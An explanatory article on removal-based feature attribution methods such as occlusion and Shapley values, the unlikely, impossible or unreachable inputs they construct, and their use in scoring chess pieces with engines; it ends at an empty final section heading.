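# Explaining models by removing features: impossible inputs and the limits of acting on attribution scores

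## How removing features produces an attribution score

Removal-based attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by removing part of the input and running the model again. The more the output changes, the higher the score given to the removed part. Analysts use these scores to see why a model turned down a loan or flagged a payment as fraud, and engineers use them to check whether an image classifier responds to the object in a photograph or to the background. Legal pressure adds to the demand for explanations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in European data-protection law and the notices that American lenders owe to people they refuse.

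Most models cannot run on an input with a missing feature, so a removal method has to substitute something for it. The resulting input may never occur in practice, or may be impossible. Researchers disagree about how much this harms the scores. Even with better inputs, a score describes how the model's output depends on a feature, and a person who changes that feature may not get the result they hoped for.

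### Features and scores

A feature is one piece of the information a model receives. A model that decides on loans might use age, employment and the sum of past transactions as features. For an image classifier, the features are pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels. An attribution score is a number given to one feature for one prediction, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

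Attribution scores are easy to calculate for a linear model. The output is a constant plus a sum of terms $\beta_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its fixed coefficient, so $\beta_i x_i$ is a natural candidate for the feature's score. As Chen and colleagues observe, this score involves an implicit comparison with the output at $x_i = 0$. For a feature such as age, zero is an odd value to compare a loan applicant with. Comparing with the average applicant instead gives the same applicant a different score under the same model, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the average value of the feature.

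Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no single coefficient per feature. A removal-based method tests what a feature does in such a model by removing the feature and measuring how the output changes.

### Three choices behind every method

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 published methods and found that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the results.

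Methods differ in how they remove features. Some set the missing features to zero or to a default such as grey pixels. Others blur a region of the image, fill it in with a generative model, or substitute values from other rows of the dataset. The altered input is called a perturbed input. A few methods avoid having to fill in missing features by training a separate model for each set of features, but this takes a lot of computation, and the scores may no longer describe the original model.

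The method usually tracks how the prediction for one input, such as the probability of a particular class, changes as features are removed. It can also track the model's error on that input, which requires the correct answer, or the average error over a whole dataset. Scores based on average error describe the model in general and have little to do with any one decision.

A summary is necessary because the number of possible feature sets doubles with every feature added, producing too many outputs for anyone to read. The simplest summary removes one feature at a time from the complete input, while another adds one feature to an empty input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple additive formula to the model's outputs on many perturbed inputs and uses the coefficients as scores. The most popular summary in the survey is the Shapley value, which averages over many different sets of features.

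Because the choices are independent, a user can combine any removal rule with any output and any summary. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Many familiar tools are closely related. For example, a permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset, so that each row receives another row's value, and measures how much the average error grows. It removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does with patches of a photograph.

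### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input and measures how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a small dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

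The occlusion score of a part is the model's output on the complete input minus its output with that part hidden. Laid over the input, the scores form a saliency map, whose resolution depends on the patch used to hide each part. *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), a paper on error correction in quantum computers, gives a small example in which a 4 by 4 pixel patch, moved four pixels at a time over a 28 by 28 image, produces a 7 by 7 map. That takes 49 runs of the model on perturbed inputs and one on the original.

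Papers differ on whether to keep the sign of the change. The quantum paper squares the change in the model's error, so its map shows where the patch mattered but not whether the error rose or fell. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced another way of drawing saliency maps, keeps the plain difference in its occlusion experiments. A drop in the score for "tiger cat" marks a region as evidence for that class, while a rise may mean that the patch has covered a competing object. The experiments used square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and 35 gave a reasonable compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The person drawing the map therefore chooses what fills the patch and how large it is before the model produces any output.

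Occlusion needs only one model run per part, but it handles redundancy badly. Suppose an image contains two clues and either is enough for the classifier. Hiding either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is still visible. Both clues therefore score zero, although the prediction depends entirely on them. A method has to remove features in groups to detect this.

### The Shapley value

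Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value to game theory in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group earns together. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the rise in profit when they join a group of colleagues, averaged over all possible groups. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

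In attribution the features take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit. A coalition is the set of features left in place in one perturbed input. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the coalition $S$ are known. With every feature in place it returns the ordinary prediction. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

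$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features. The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that excludes $i$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution, the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by imagining that the features arrive one by one in a random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $i$.

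As an example of the formula, suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.6 when only A is known, 0.4 when only B is known, and 1.0 when both are known. The features can be revealed in two orders, A first or B first, each with probability one half.

| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
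| B, then A | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two scores add up to 0.8, the gap between the output with both features (1.0) and the output with neither (0.2). Their sum would match the gap for any other outputs too, because in either order the steps lead from the output with neither feature to the output with both.

Occlusion gives different scores for the same model. Deleting A alone lowers the output by 0.6, from 1.0 to 0.4, and deleting B alone lowers it by 0.4. These scores add up to 1.0, more than the whole gap of 0.8, because A and B interact. On its own, A raises the output by 0.4 and B raises it by 0.2, so the remaining 0.2 of the gap appears only when both are present. Occlusion counts that joint part in full for each feature, whereas the Shapley value splits it evenly. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things.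 Occlusion's 0.6 is how much the output would fall without A, while the Shapley value of 0.5 is A's share when the gap is divided between the two features. In the earlier case of the two redundant clues, where occlusion gave zero to both, the Shapley value gives each clue half of the gap.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the gap between the value function $v$ with all features and with none, two features score equally if they contribute equally to every coalition, a feature scores zero if it never changes $v$, and adding two value functions adds their scores. These conditions are a large part of the method's appeal, but they hold relative to $v$, which whoever runs the method has to supply.

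Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized the approach as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the *de facto* standard for feature attribution. The main practical obstacle is the number of coalitions, which is 1,048,576 for a model with 20 features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, therefore evaluates only a sample of coalitions and estimates the scores from them by weighted regression.

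### What stands in for a missing feature

The formula needs $v(S)$ for every coalition, but a trained model supplies it only for the complete input. For every other coalition, the user has to decide what replaces the missing features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) focuses on three common rules for doing this.

- **Baseline removal** replaces a removed feature by a fixed reference value: $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$.
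- **Marginal removal** fills in removed features from the data without regard to the features that were kept, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- **Conditional removal** fills in removed features with values that occur together with the features that were kept, and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ the kept values, $\bar S$ the set of removed features, $b$ the reference input, $X$ an input drawn at random from the data, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average.

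*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) includes an example that illustrates the difference. It lists six loan applicants, aged 63, 26, 54, 22, 35 and 63, and the model receives four features for each. The model rejected the 35-year-old, who is in the life stage "middle", is self-employed, and has transactions totalling 119. Suppose we remove this applicant's age and keep the other three features. Baseline removal might replace it with 44, roughly the average of the six ages. Marginal removal runs the model with each of the six ages, always alongside "middle", self-employed and 119, and averages the outputs. Conditional removal uses only ages that fit the kept values. Among the six applicants, "middle" occurs only with 35 and 54. If employment and transactions must match too, only the applicant's own row is left, so conditional removal usually relies on a statistical estimate of which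 values occur together.

The removal rule affects the scores even when the model and the input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1 in the input. With a baseline of 0 for both, the Shapley values are ½ and ½. If the first number's baseline is 1 instead, its score falls to 0 and the second number's score rises to 1, because replacing the first number with its baseline leaves the input unchanged.

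Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal, then simplified the computation by treating the features as independent. Under that assumption, conditional removal becomes marginal removal, which is the default in Kernel SHAP. Researchers still dispute which of the two is right. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

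Very few of the inputs behind a score are real observations, whichever removal rule the user picks. The loan applicant's four features form 16 coalitions. The complete coalition is the applicant's own row, and under marginal removal the empty coalition consists of other applicants' real rows. The other 14 combine some of this applicant's values with values from elsewhere in the data. Standard methods, including occlusion and Kernel SHAP, compute every score using model outputs on constructed inputs. Exceptions include methods that train a separate model for each feature set and the measure proposed in *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022), which uses only observed combinations of values.

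## Unlikely, impossible, invalid and unreachable inputs

Some perturbed inputs look like ordinary data. Others are very rare, contradict themselves, or break the rules of the domain. Data can show that an input is rare, but showing that it contradicts itself requires the definitions of the features. Checking whether a chess position can be reached may require working out which moves could have led to it.

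### Combinations that do not occur

In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler write that inputs mixed from several observations can be "unlikely, physically impossible, or even logically impossible".

An unlikely input combines values that could occur together but rarely do. Their example combines the youngest age in a set of criminal defendants with the largest number of prior arrests. No definition or law of nature rules out such a person, but a model's training data will contain almost no one like that.

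A physically impossible input, such as an adult 180 centimetres tall who weighs five kilograms, fits the features' definitions but cannot occur in nature.

A logically impossible input contradicts the meaning of its own features. Mase, Owen and Seiler mention people who graduated from high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, patients whose minimum oxygen saturation is higher than their average, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. Systolic pressure is the peak in each heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the low point, so the definitions alone rule out the last example.

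Because logical contradictions follow from definitions, a programmer can often write a rule against them, for example that the year of graduation must come after the year of birth. This is a static rule, meaning that it applies to a single input and ignores how the input came about. An input that breaks a static rule is invalid. Marginal removal can easily produce invalid inputs. In the loan example, it paired the age of 22 with the life stage "middle", which is invalid if the lender calculates life stage from age.

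Baseline removal can also produce impossible inputs. Suppose one feature records whether a person has children and another whether their first child is a boy. For the parent of a first-born boy, replacing the first feature with a baseline of "no" produces a person who has no children but whose first child is a boy. Mase, Owen and Seiler point out that, in a similar case, changing only one of the two features is meaningless.

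The same operation can produce different kinds of faults. The three statisticians plotted people's hip size against their waist size, then shuffled one measurement so that each person received someone else's. Each measurement was still real, but hip and waist size tend to increase together. Shuffling breaks that link, so some of the new pairs match no likely human physique. They did the same with the crime rate and the share of land zoned for large lots in Boston housing data. In the real data, at least one of the two is always near its default value. Shuffling creates districts with high crime and many large lots, which they call quite improbable but not logically impossible.

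Comparing features two at a time does not catch every bad combination. In the paper's example with three yes/no features, every combination occurs except "yes, yes, no". Each pair of values in that combination also occurs in another one (the first two occur in "yes, yes, yes", for instance), so only a check on all three features together would find the problem.

### What makes a chess position illegal

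Chess allows a sharper classification because it has exact rules and every position in a real game has a history. Removal methods for chess take pieces off the board and re-evaluate the position with an engine, a program that scores positions. Spinnato (2025) calculates Shapley values for pieces this way in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, and warns that many of the altered positions "may not be legally reachable from the original game state".

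Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess, in force since January 2023, a position is illegal if no sequence of legal moves could have produced it (FIDE, 2022). A board without a black king is illegal because the Laws forbid capturing a king. A position can also be illegal when nothing on the board looks wrong.

Under FIDE's wording, a position is legal if legal moves could have produced it, even if the players made illegal ones. Bill Smythe gives an example in *Illegal Positions*, a thread on a US Chess forum. Black moves a knight from g8 to c5 and, on the next turn, back to g8, while White advances two pawns. Both knight moves are illegal, but the final position is legal because the knight could have gone to f6 and back instead.

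People who work on chess programs often use "illegal" more narrowly. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) value a piece by removing it and comparing two engine evaluations. They call a position illegal if a king is missing, or if the removal exposes the king of the player who has just moved. In one of their examples, White is to move and a piece on g6 blocks an attack from e4 on the black king on h7. Without that piece, Black would have ended the previous turn with the king under attack, which the Laws prohibit.

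These two faults make a position invalid because anyone can spot them from the board and the side to move. The positions unreachable from the opening include every invalid position and many others that break no static rule.

There are therefore three separate questions about a perturbed chess position: whether an engine accepts it, whether a legal game could reach it from the starting position, and whether legal play could reach it from the position under analysis.

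### What an engine accepts

Whether an engine accepts a position depends on how its programmers wrote the input check. In March 2026 Tomasz Sobczyk tightened the check in Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. In a note published on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026), he explains that the engine rejects positions it may not handle correctly, and that the choice of which to reject is "NOT guided by illegality of the position". Stockfish 19, which includes stricter validation, prints a critical-error message and shuts down when the check fails.

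Engines can also accept invalid positions by mistake. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-1044* (2026) lists a June 2026 correction to a Stockfish test that should have rejected any position with a pawn on the first or eighth rank. Because of a coding error, the test checked only a1, b1 and c1, so Stockfish accepted a white pawn on d8, where a pawn must already have become another piece.

Separate validity checkers are stricter in some ways, but they can't show that a position is reachable either. The Python library python-chess tests for missing or extra kings, pawns on the first or last rank, false castling rights and several other faults. According to its *Core* documentation, a position can pass all these tests and still be unreachable.

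Some of its tests do catch unreachable positions. One flags boards where too many pieces give check at once. Another, according to the python-chess changelog, flags boards where two long-range pieces check the king along the same line, because such positions cannot arise and they break Stockfish. Engines may handle other unreachable positions well. In the forum thread *Position Causes Stockfish and Komodo To Crash* (2020), one participant described a board where three white knights check the black king together. Another participant, Michel, doubted that Stockfish would have trouble with it, and called it illegal only in the sense that "it has no ancestor", meaning that no legal move leads to it.

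### A double check that no move could have given

The following position shows how removing pieces can create an unreachable board without breaking any obvious rule. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and *n* stands for a knight. It is Black's turn.

```
8   R  .  .  n  k  .  .  .
7   .  .  .  .  p  .  .  .
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
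3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  R  .  K  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

A rook attacks along its row and column until it meets another piece. The knight on d8 blocks the rook on a8, and the pawn on e7 blocks the rook on e1, so the black king is safe. If we remove the knight and the pawn, both rooks attack the king at once, which is called a double check. This double check cannot happen in a real game, although others can.

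Black is to move, so White moved last. Black could not legally have ended the previous turn with their king in check, so neither rook was giving check before White's last move. That move must therefore have started both checks.

A rook's check starts when the rook arrives on its square or when something leaves a square between it and the king. Those squares are b8, c8 and d8 for the rook on a8, and e2 to e7 for the rook on e1. The piece White moved last is still on the board, so it is one of the rooks or the king.

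- **The rook on a8 moved last.** The rook on e1 was then already giving check, unless the moving rook had been standing in its way on e2 to e7. A rook cannot get from any of those squares to a8 in one move, because a8 is in neither the same row nor the same column.
- **The rook on e1 moved last.** It would have had to come from b8, c8 or d8, to stop blocking the other rook. None of those squares shares a row or column with e1.
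- **A pawn became the rook on a8.** It came from a7, or from b7 with a capture. Neither square is in the way of the rook on e1, which would already have been giving check.
- **The king moved to g1.** It came from a neighbouring square, and none of these lies between a rook and the black king. Castling on that side would have left a rook on f1, and there is no rook there.

A capture does not help in any of these cases. The captured piece would have stood where the white piece landed, on a8, e1 or g1, so it would not have been blocking either rook. The one exception in chess is the *en passant* capture, where a pawn takes a pawn on a different square from the one it lands on. That would leave a white pawn on the board, and White has none.

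The proof depends on where the rooks stand. With a rook on d8 instead of a8, the double check would be possible, because a white pawn on e7 could capture a piece on d8 and become a rook there, checking the king and unblocking the rook on e1 in the same move. A pawn cannot get from the e-column to a8 in one move.

Making it White's turn would not fix the position, because Black would have just left the Black king in check. With Black to move, the board passes python-chess's documented tests, because only two pieces give check, and those pieces and the king are not all on one line. So software can accept a position that can be proved unreachable with this short argument.

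### A removal that a capture could bring about

Removing only the knight leaves the rook on a8 giving check, while the pawn still blocks the rook on e1. Legal play can reach this position from the original one.

No single capture is enough, because a capturing piece moves to the square of the piece it takes. When the white rook takes the knight, it ends up on d8, not a8. It has to return, and Black's king has to be back on e8 when it does. This sequence works:

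1. Black's king moves to f7, and the rook on a8 takes the knight on d8.
2. The king moves to g7, and the rook goes to d4.
3. The king returns to f7, and the rook goes to a4.
4. The king returns to e8, and the rook goes to a8, giving check.

The board now matches the original without the knight, and it is again Black's turn. A similar sequence removes only the pawn, with the other rook making the capture. Legal play can therefore remove either piece alone, but it cannot remove both and leave everything else in place. Likewise, in the example with three yes/no features, each pair of values was possible but the full combination was not. Removing one piece at a time never produces the impossible double check, but an exact Shapley calculation includes it because it covers every coalition of the four pieces other than the kings.

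### The opening and the current position

A position can be reachable from the opening but not from the game in progress, because some moves have effects that cannot be undone. For example, pawns never move backwards, and a king that has moved can never castle.

Suppose White has a king on e1, a rook on h1 and a pawn on a4, and still has the right to castle. Black has a king on e8 and a knight on b8, and it is Black's turn. An analyst removes the knight and changes nothing else, so White keeps the right to castle. Spinnato's method also carries castling rights over to the altered board.

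No legal play leads from the current position to the altered one. Only White's king, rook or pawn could capture the knight. If the king or rook takes it, White loses the right to castle, and if the pawn takes it, the pawn cannot return to a4. But a different legal game could have reached the altered position from the opening. A white bishop could have taken the knight, and Black's king could have taken the bishop, before the white pawn advanced to a4.

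To test reachability, an analyst starts from the opening to find out whether a position can occur in some legal game, or from the current position to find out whether it can still occur in this one. If the current position came from legal play, any position reachable from it is also reachable from the opening.

### Reachable positions that the agent never visits

A position that legal play can reach may still never occur when a particular agent, meaning any player or program that chooses moves, is playing. In the sequence that removed the knight, Black's king moved back to e8 just in time to be checked, and White took three moves to return a rook to the corner. Every move was legal, but two players trying to win would have little reason to play this way.

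The positions an agent visits depend on its own choices and its opponents' choices. If a model learned only from the agent's games, a legal position that never occurred in them may be off-distribution for that model. A stronger agent, or one with a different playing style, would visit different positions.

Human games vary widely in the positions they contain. Tang and colleagues collected one dataset from slow games between grandmasters and another from Magnus Carlsen's games, including fast online ones. In one online game, Carlsen moved White's king and queen to each other's squares during the opening. A training set of only conventional games might contain nothing like that position, although it comes from a real game by a former world champion.

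### Why a data distribution has no visible edge

The rules of chess determine whether a position is reachable. Proving that a position is unreachable may take a long argument, but collecting more games would not change the answer. No comparable rules determine which hip and waist measurements, or which crime rates and lot sizes, can occur together, so an analyst has to infer this from a sample.

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where data can occur. Mase, Owen and Seiler note that algorithms exist to judge whether a point is out of distribution, but that there is no reliable way to find exactly where the support ends.

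A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a combination of values has probability $p$, and a dataset contains $n$ independent observations. The chance that the combination never appears is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a possible combination of features has probability $p$ of one in a thousand, the chance that it is missing from a dataset of a thousand rows is about 37%. With a probability of three in a thousand, it would still be missing about 5% of the time. When it is missing, the analyst sees the same gap as if the combination were impossible.

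A larger dataset reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. With a million rows, a combination that has a probability of one in a million is still absent about 37% of the time. Some standard statistical models also have no boundary between possible and impossible values. The normal distribution gives every range of values some probability, however far out, so under such a model a bizarre body shape is extremely rare but not impossible.

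An analyst also can't treat every unseen input as off-distribution. When Tang and colleagues split their chess games into 80% for training and 20% for validation, about 6 to 8% of the validation positions also appeared in the training data, mostly because different games shared opening moves. The rest were new to the model, although they came from the same collection of games.

A detector for off-distribution inputs therefore has to compare new inputs with known ones, and someone has to choose how much difference to tolerate. A cut-off loose enough to accept unusual but real people also accepts some impossible ones. The choice also depends on which data count as the reference, since the people a model is used on may differ from those it was trained on.

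## Removing pieces from a chess position

Chess players imagined positions with a piece missing long before engines could evaluate them. Spinnato points to teachers such as Mark Dvoretsky, who encouraged players to imagine removing pieces to see what matters. Spinnato's method has an engine evaluate the altered positions and combines the results into a Shapley value for each piece.

### From centipawns to a winning chance

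Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers for White. The scale has no upper limit, and engines often represent a forced checkmate by an arbitrary huge number. One such number would swamp everything else in a Shapley average. Spinnato therefore converts the engine's score $s$ into a probability that White wins:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

The constant $\beta$ is about 0.00368, the value used by the chess site Lichess. An even position gives 0.5, a one-pawn lead 0.59, a ten-pawn lead 0.975 and an eleven-pawn lead 0.983. An extra pawn therefore adds nine percentage points in an even game, but less than one percentage point for a player who is already ten pawns ahead.

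The features are all the pieces except the two kings. A removed piece leaves an empty square, so this is baseline removal, with "empty" as the reference value. The side to move stays the same. When only the kings remain, the game is a draw, so the value is 0.5. The scores therefore add up to the difference between White's winning chance and 0.5.

Spinnato used Stockfish 17.1, with up to five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. He capped altered boards at 10,000 per position. A position with 14 pieces besides the kings has 16,384 coalitions. He puts the practical limit at around that size, and analyzing a position that large took about five minutes on a laptop. The opening position has 30 pieces besides the kings and more than a billion coalitions.

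### A queen against two rooks

One of Spinnato's examples is small enough to check by hand. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4. Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6. It is White's turn, and the engine considers the position even. The three pieces form eight coalitions, for which Spinnato gives these winning chances for White:

| Pieces left besides the kings | White's winning chance |
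|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Rook on e3 | 0.980 |
| Rook on e4 | 0.983 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Queen | 0.017 |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 0.283 |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 0.277 |
| All three | 0.500 |

The rook on e3 can join four different coalitions. It adds 0.480 to the bare kings, 0.266 to the queen, 0.014 to the other rook and 0.223 to both together. The Shapley formula gives the smallest and largest coalitions a weight of one third each and the two in between one sixth each:

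$$\frac{0.480}{3} + \frac{0.266}{6} + \frac{0.014}{6} + \frac{0.223}{3} \approx 0.28$$

The other rook also scores 0.28 and the queen scores −0.56, so the three scores cancel out, as they must in an even position.

Taking the rook on e3 off the actual board would lower White's chance by only 0.22, less than the rook's score of 0.28. The score is higher mainly because 0.16 of it comes from the comparison with the bare kings, where there is no queen to fight and no second rook to help. Spinnato acknowledges that a score averages over many boards, so a player can't tell from it what would happen if that one piece disappeared.

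### A pawn that helps the other side

All eight boards in that example are legal. Removing the rook on e4 leaves White's king in check from the queen, but it is White's turn, so White can respond. If it were Black's turn, removing the rook would make the board illegal.

When the engine rejects a board, Spinnato's program gives the turn to the other side and tries again. If the engine still rejects the board, the program records a value of 0.5, as if the game were a draw.

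The first rule matters in Spinnato's most striking example, which he also gives in a blog post. It is White's turn, and White's winning chance is only 0.03.

```
8   Q  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7   .  .  .  r  p  k  p  .
6   .  .  .  .  p  .  p  .
5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  K  .  .  P  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  R  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  q  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
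```

White's pawn on f4 scores about −0.16, which means that it helps Black. It does so by blocking White's rook on f3. Without the pawn, the rook attacks the black king on f7. White's queen covers e8, f8 and g8, the rook covers f6, and Black's pawns fill the other four squares around the king. No black piece can take the rook or block the check, so Black is checkmated.

But it is White's turn, and Black cannot legally have left the king under attack. The program therefore has to give Black the turn before the engine can detect the checkmate. The altered board then differs from the original in both the missing pawn and the player to move.

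This happens often in the calculation. The nine pieces besides the kings form 512 coalitions. The rook is present and the pawn is absent in 128 of them, and in all 128 the rook attacks the black king because no other piece stands between them. If the engine rejects them all, the program switches the turn on a quarter of the boards. These boards carry half the weight in the pawn's score, since the rook joins before the pawn in half of all orders.

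Spinnato's reading of the position is still right, because the pawn blocks the rook. The size of the score is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of the pawn with the effect of whose turn it is, and no legal position with White to move would separate the two.

In this example, removing the pawn and switching the turn takes White from almost certain defeat to having won, a change of about 0.97, while the pawn's score is 0.16 in size. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object to removal methods in chess because taking away a single piece usually changes the nature of the position, which makes that piece's contribution hard to isolate. They instead train a chess network together with a mask that hides part of the board.

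### What a default value of 0.5 can do

Switching the turn does not make the position legal if both kings are in check, because the side that is not to move is in check either way. The program then uses 0.5.

Suppose a position has two pieces besides the kings, A for White and B for Black. To keep the arithmetic simple, let White's winning chance be 0.5 with neither piece, 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 0.5 with both. Now suppose the engine rejects the board with A alone, so the program records 0.5 for it instead of 1.

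| Order of arrival | Correct values | A-only board set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A adds 0.5, B adds −0.5 | A adds 0, B adds 0 |
| B, then A | A adds 0.5, B adds −0.5 | A adds 0.5, B adds −0.5 |
| Score | A: +0.5, B: −0.5 | A: +0.25, B: −0.25 |

One default value has halved both scores. B's score changes even though the engine accepted the board with B alone, because the calculation also measures what B adds when A is already on the board. The scores in each column add up to zero, as they should when the full position and the bare kings have the same evaluation, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

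Spinnato describes the default of 0.5 as a way to keep the scores well defined while introducing as little bias as possible. The bias depends on how far 0.5 is from a sensible value for the board and on the board's weight.

His example about pins contains a board of this kind. A pinned piece shields its king from an attacker. White is to move, with a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3, and Black has a king on a8, a rook on a7 and a queen on b7. The black queen shields its king from the bishop, and the white queen shields its king from the black queen. If we remove both queens, the bishop attacks the black king and the rook attacks the white king, so the board is illegal whoever moves next.

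The default causes little error here. With four pieces, the value of a two-piece board has a weight of one twelfth in each score. Even if the correct value were 0 or 1, no score would be wrong by more than about 0.04. The actual error is probably smaller, because a rook against a bishop without pawns is usually a draw. The error was larger in the invented example, where the rejected board had a weight of one half and its correct value was as far from 0.5 as possible. A position with more pieces gives each board less weight, but may also produce more boards that the engine rejects.

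### How well the scores match chess knowledge

Spinnato supports his method with positions whose main features are familiar to chess players. In an endgame where a bishop outmanoeuvres a knight, the bishop scores 0.36 and the knight 0.26, ignoring the signs. In another endgame, where the knight is the better piece, it scores 0.40 and the bishop 0.27. A black rook trapped among pawns scores 0.32, while White's more active rook scores 0.56.

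These results agree with what a chess teacher would say, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. In all three positions, the two sides have the same number of pawns and one other piece each, and the winning side has the better piece. The scores have to add up to that side's advantage, so its pawns and piece together must score more than the opponent's. The method could still have assigned the difference to the pawns instead of the better piece. A harder test would use even positions in which one side has the better piece and the other has some compensation for it.

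A low score can also mislead, because a piece that is essential to the fastest checkmate can score almost nothing if White would still win slowly without it. In one puzzle, White can force checkmate in two moves, and White's knight scores only 0.02. Spinnato suggests that a solver can ignore the knight and concentrate on the other pieces. But White's winning chance is 0.999 and would be nearly as high if the checkmate took twenty moves, so the knight could score this low even if the two-move checkmate depends on it.

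The scores depend on the engine too. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela, an engine built around a neural network, on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gave White a winning chance of 0.91 and Leela 0.67. In absolute value, White's rook on f6 scored 0.41 and Black's queen on h8 scored 0.30 with Stockfish, while both scored 0.35 with Leela. Some of this difference may come from sampling, because the position has 16 pieces besides the kings and 10,000 boards can cover at most about 15% of the coalitions.

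Kings receive no score because engines cannot evaluate a board without one. This is a serious gap, since king safety matters so much in chess. Spinnato illustrates it with a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov in which White's best move was a quiet king move to g1. One thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, avoids the problem by moving the king instead of removing it.

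Spinnato also acknowledges that a score is not advice about which piece to move. He recommends the scores as a teaching aid but has not yet tested whether they help people learn.

### Removing one piece at a time

PAWN, the system by Tang and colleagues, avoids coalitions. The value of a piece $x$ in a position $P$ is

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

where $E$ is the engine's evaluation in centipawns and $P \setminus x$ is the position without the piece. Tang and colleagues say that they adopt Spinnato's definition, but the two differ. His scores average over every coalition, whereas theirs are occlusion scores. In the example with the queen and two rooks, this is the difference between 0.28 and 0.22 for the rook on e3, if both are measured as winning chances.

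Each piece needs only two evaluations, one of which it shares with the other pieces in the position, so the method was practical on a large scale. The dataset of Magnus Carlsen's games contains 11.7 million piece values from 6,925 games, and the grandmaster dataset contains 12.3 million from 7,656. Tang and colleagues used both datasets to train a neural network that predicts a piece's value without running the engine. On grandmaster games it had not seen, its predictions differed from the values calculated with Stockfish by an average of 0.65 pawns. This error measures how closely the network reproduces the removal scores, so it would not reveal any distortion the network learned from them.

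The removal scores are unusually low for the strongest pieces. Knights and bishops score 3.29 and 3.54 pawns, close to the values that chess books give. Rooks score 3.77 and queens 5.14, although their usual values are about 5 and between 9 and 10. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is due to Stockfish's evaluation, which its developers now calibrate to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who has lost a knight for nothing is already likely to lose the game, so losing a queen instead makes less difference than the queen's usual value implies.

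PAWN skips a piece when removing it is illegal. About 1% of values, or roughly 120,000 in each dataset, are missing, either for this reason or because Stockfish behaves unpredictably when it runs on several processor cores. Tang and colleagues did not investigate whether the gaps bias the results.

The pieces skipped because removing them is illegal are the ones that shield the king of the player who has just moved, so the gaps are not random. Some of these pieces matter a great deal. PAWN would give no score to White's pawn on f4 in Spinnato's example, or to the black queen that shields its king from the bishop. Spinnato's method scores these pieces, but only by changing whose turn it is.

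PAWN also ignores interactions between pieces, as its developers acknowledge. When either of two defenders could stop an attack alone, both receive low values, like the two redundant clues in an image.

### Explaining a move instead of a position

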